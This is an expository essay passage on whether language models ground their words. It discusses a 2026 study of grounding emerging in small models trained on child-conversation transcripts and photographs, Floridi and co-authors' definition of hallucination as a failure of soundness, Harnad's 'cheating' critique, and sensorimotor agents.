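Language models use "justice" and "left" equally fluently, although many have learned from text alone. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such a model can learn to connect words with the situations they describe without being explicitly trained to do so.

Researchers trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". Each word had two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so to the models, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "horse". The models were trained only to predict the next word.

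The researchers then tested 100 common nouns. They measured how much more predictable a spoken word became when the notes mentioned the same thing instead of something else:

gain = average of log (probability with matching note ÷ probability with non-matching note)

For example, if the model gives "book" a probability of 0.2 after a note about a book and 0.05 after a note about a toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. A gain of zero would mean that the probability was the same after either note.

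The models learned the connection, and Wu and colleagues found that how often words occur together could not fully explain it. They also found that some components in the network's middle layers retrieved the relevant word from the notes and used it to predict the spoken one. In one example, a single component carried information from "horse" in the notes to the point where the model had to complete "my favorite animal is the". The effect also appeared in a state-space model, a newer type of network, but not in an older type that compresses everything it has read into a running summary.

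Nothing in the model's input marked the two kinds of "book" as related, so the model did learn the connection itself. But the notes are also text, written by a person who watched the scene and decided what was worth recording. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's classification, the model has connected representations with other representations, not with books.

Wu and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the notes with photographs. They chose DINOv2 to process the photographs because it had learned from images without any text. This removes the human descriptions, but people still chose what to photograph. Harnad would also call the result another Chinese–image dictionary, because the model can't act on the things in the pictures.

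### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Luciano Floridi, who proposed the zero semantical commitment condition with Taddeo, has applied his concerns to language models in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, written with Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé. The paper compares two routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult and interpret reliable texts, and also has direct experience of the world. A language model's route includes no direct experience. The model turns a prompt into a string of tokens, which acquires a meaning only when a person interprets it.

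The model's answer to a question h is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of statements a person could take the output to make, and P_human(h) is the set an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts. Suppose the texts support the statements that snow is white and that it is cold. An output containing only the statement that snow is white is sound, but adding that snow is magnetic would make it unsound. Floridi and his co-authors define a hallucination as a failure of soundness.

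The definition compares the model with human texts, not with the world. If all the reliable texts contained the same mistake, a model that repeated it would be sound but wrong. This fits the argument that language models avoid the grounding problem by using content people have already grounded, but it doesn't prove it, because the framework assumes that the person interpreting the output supplies its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reject that assumption, since they think training can give a model's internal states content of their own.

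Harnad agrees that language models lack grounding but prefers to say that they are "cheating". In his view, a person can learn about zebras from a definition only if they have already grounded the words in it, so a language model, which has grounded no words, cannot learn from definitions in this sense. He also thinks that the "experience" in Floridi and his co-authors' framework is too passive, because grounding a word requires the ability to do things with what it refers to.

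He concludes that the words in a definition have to be grounded for the learner but not for the teacher. A person, or a sufficiently capable robot, could therefore learn new grounded words from an ungrounded language model.

### What naive agents contribute

The naive agents have a limited form of the direct experience that Floridi and his co-authors think language models lack. When Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network makes a wrong prediction, the next sensor reading corrects it, even if written sources agree with the prediction. Language models therefore lack direct experience because developers train them on text, not because machines in general can't have it.

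Le Hir and colleagues' agent found its two bodies without corrective feedback, which counts against Harnad's view that learners need such feedback to acquire categories. Harnad could reply that the agent had nothing to use the result for, and that Modayil and Kuipers' bin-pushing robot is closer to what he means by acquiring a category. Feedback may matter less for finding a category than for giving the agent something to be right or wrong about.

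None of this settles whether a language model's words are about anything. The naive agents show one way internal states might acquire content, but they don't rule out others, such as the training on human judgements that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. The agents also have no words, so they can't show whether "left" has a meaning for a system that has read millions of sentences containing it.

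Combining the two kinds of system would be more informative. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad says that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it learned to recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to. But the robot would start with a vocabulary from human texts, so it would be hard to tell which words got their meaning from its own experience. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by teaching it made-up words, as Vera did, for things it had learned to handle but that no text describes.
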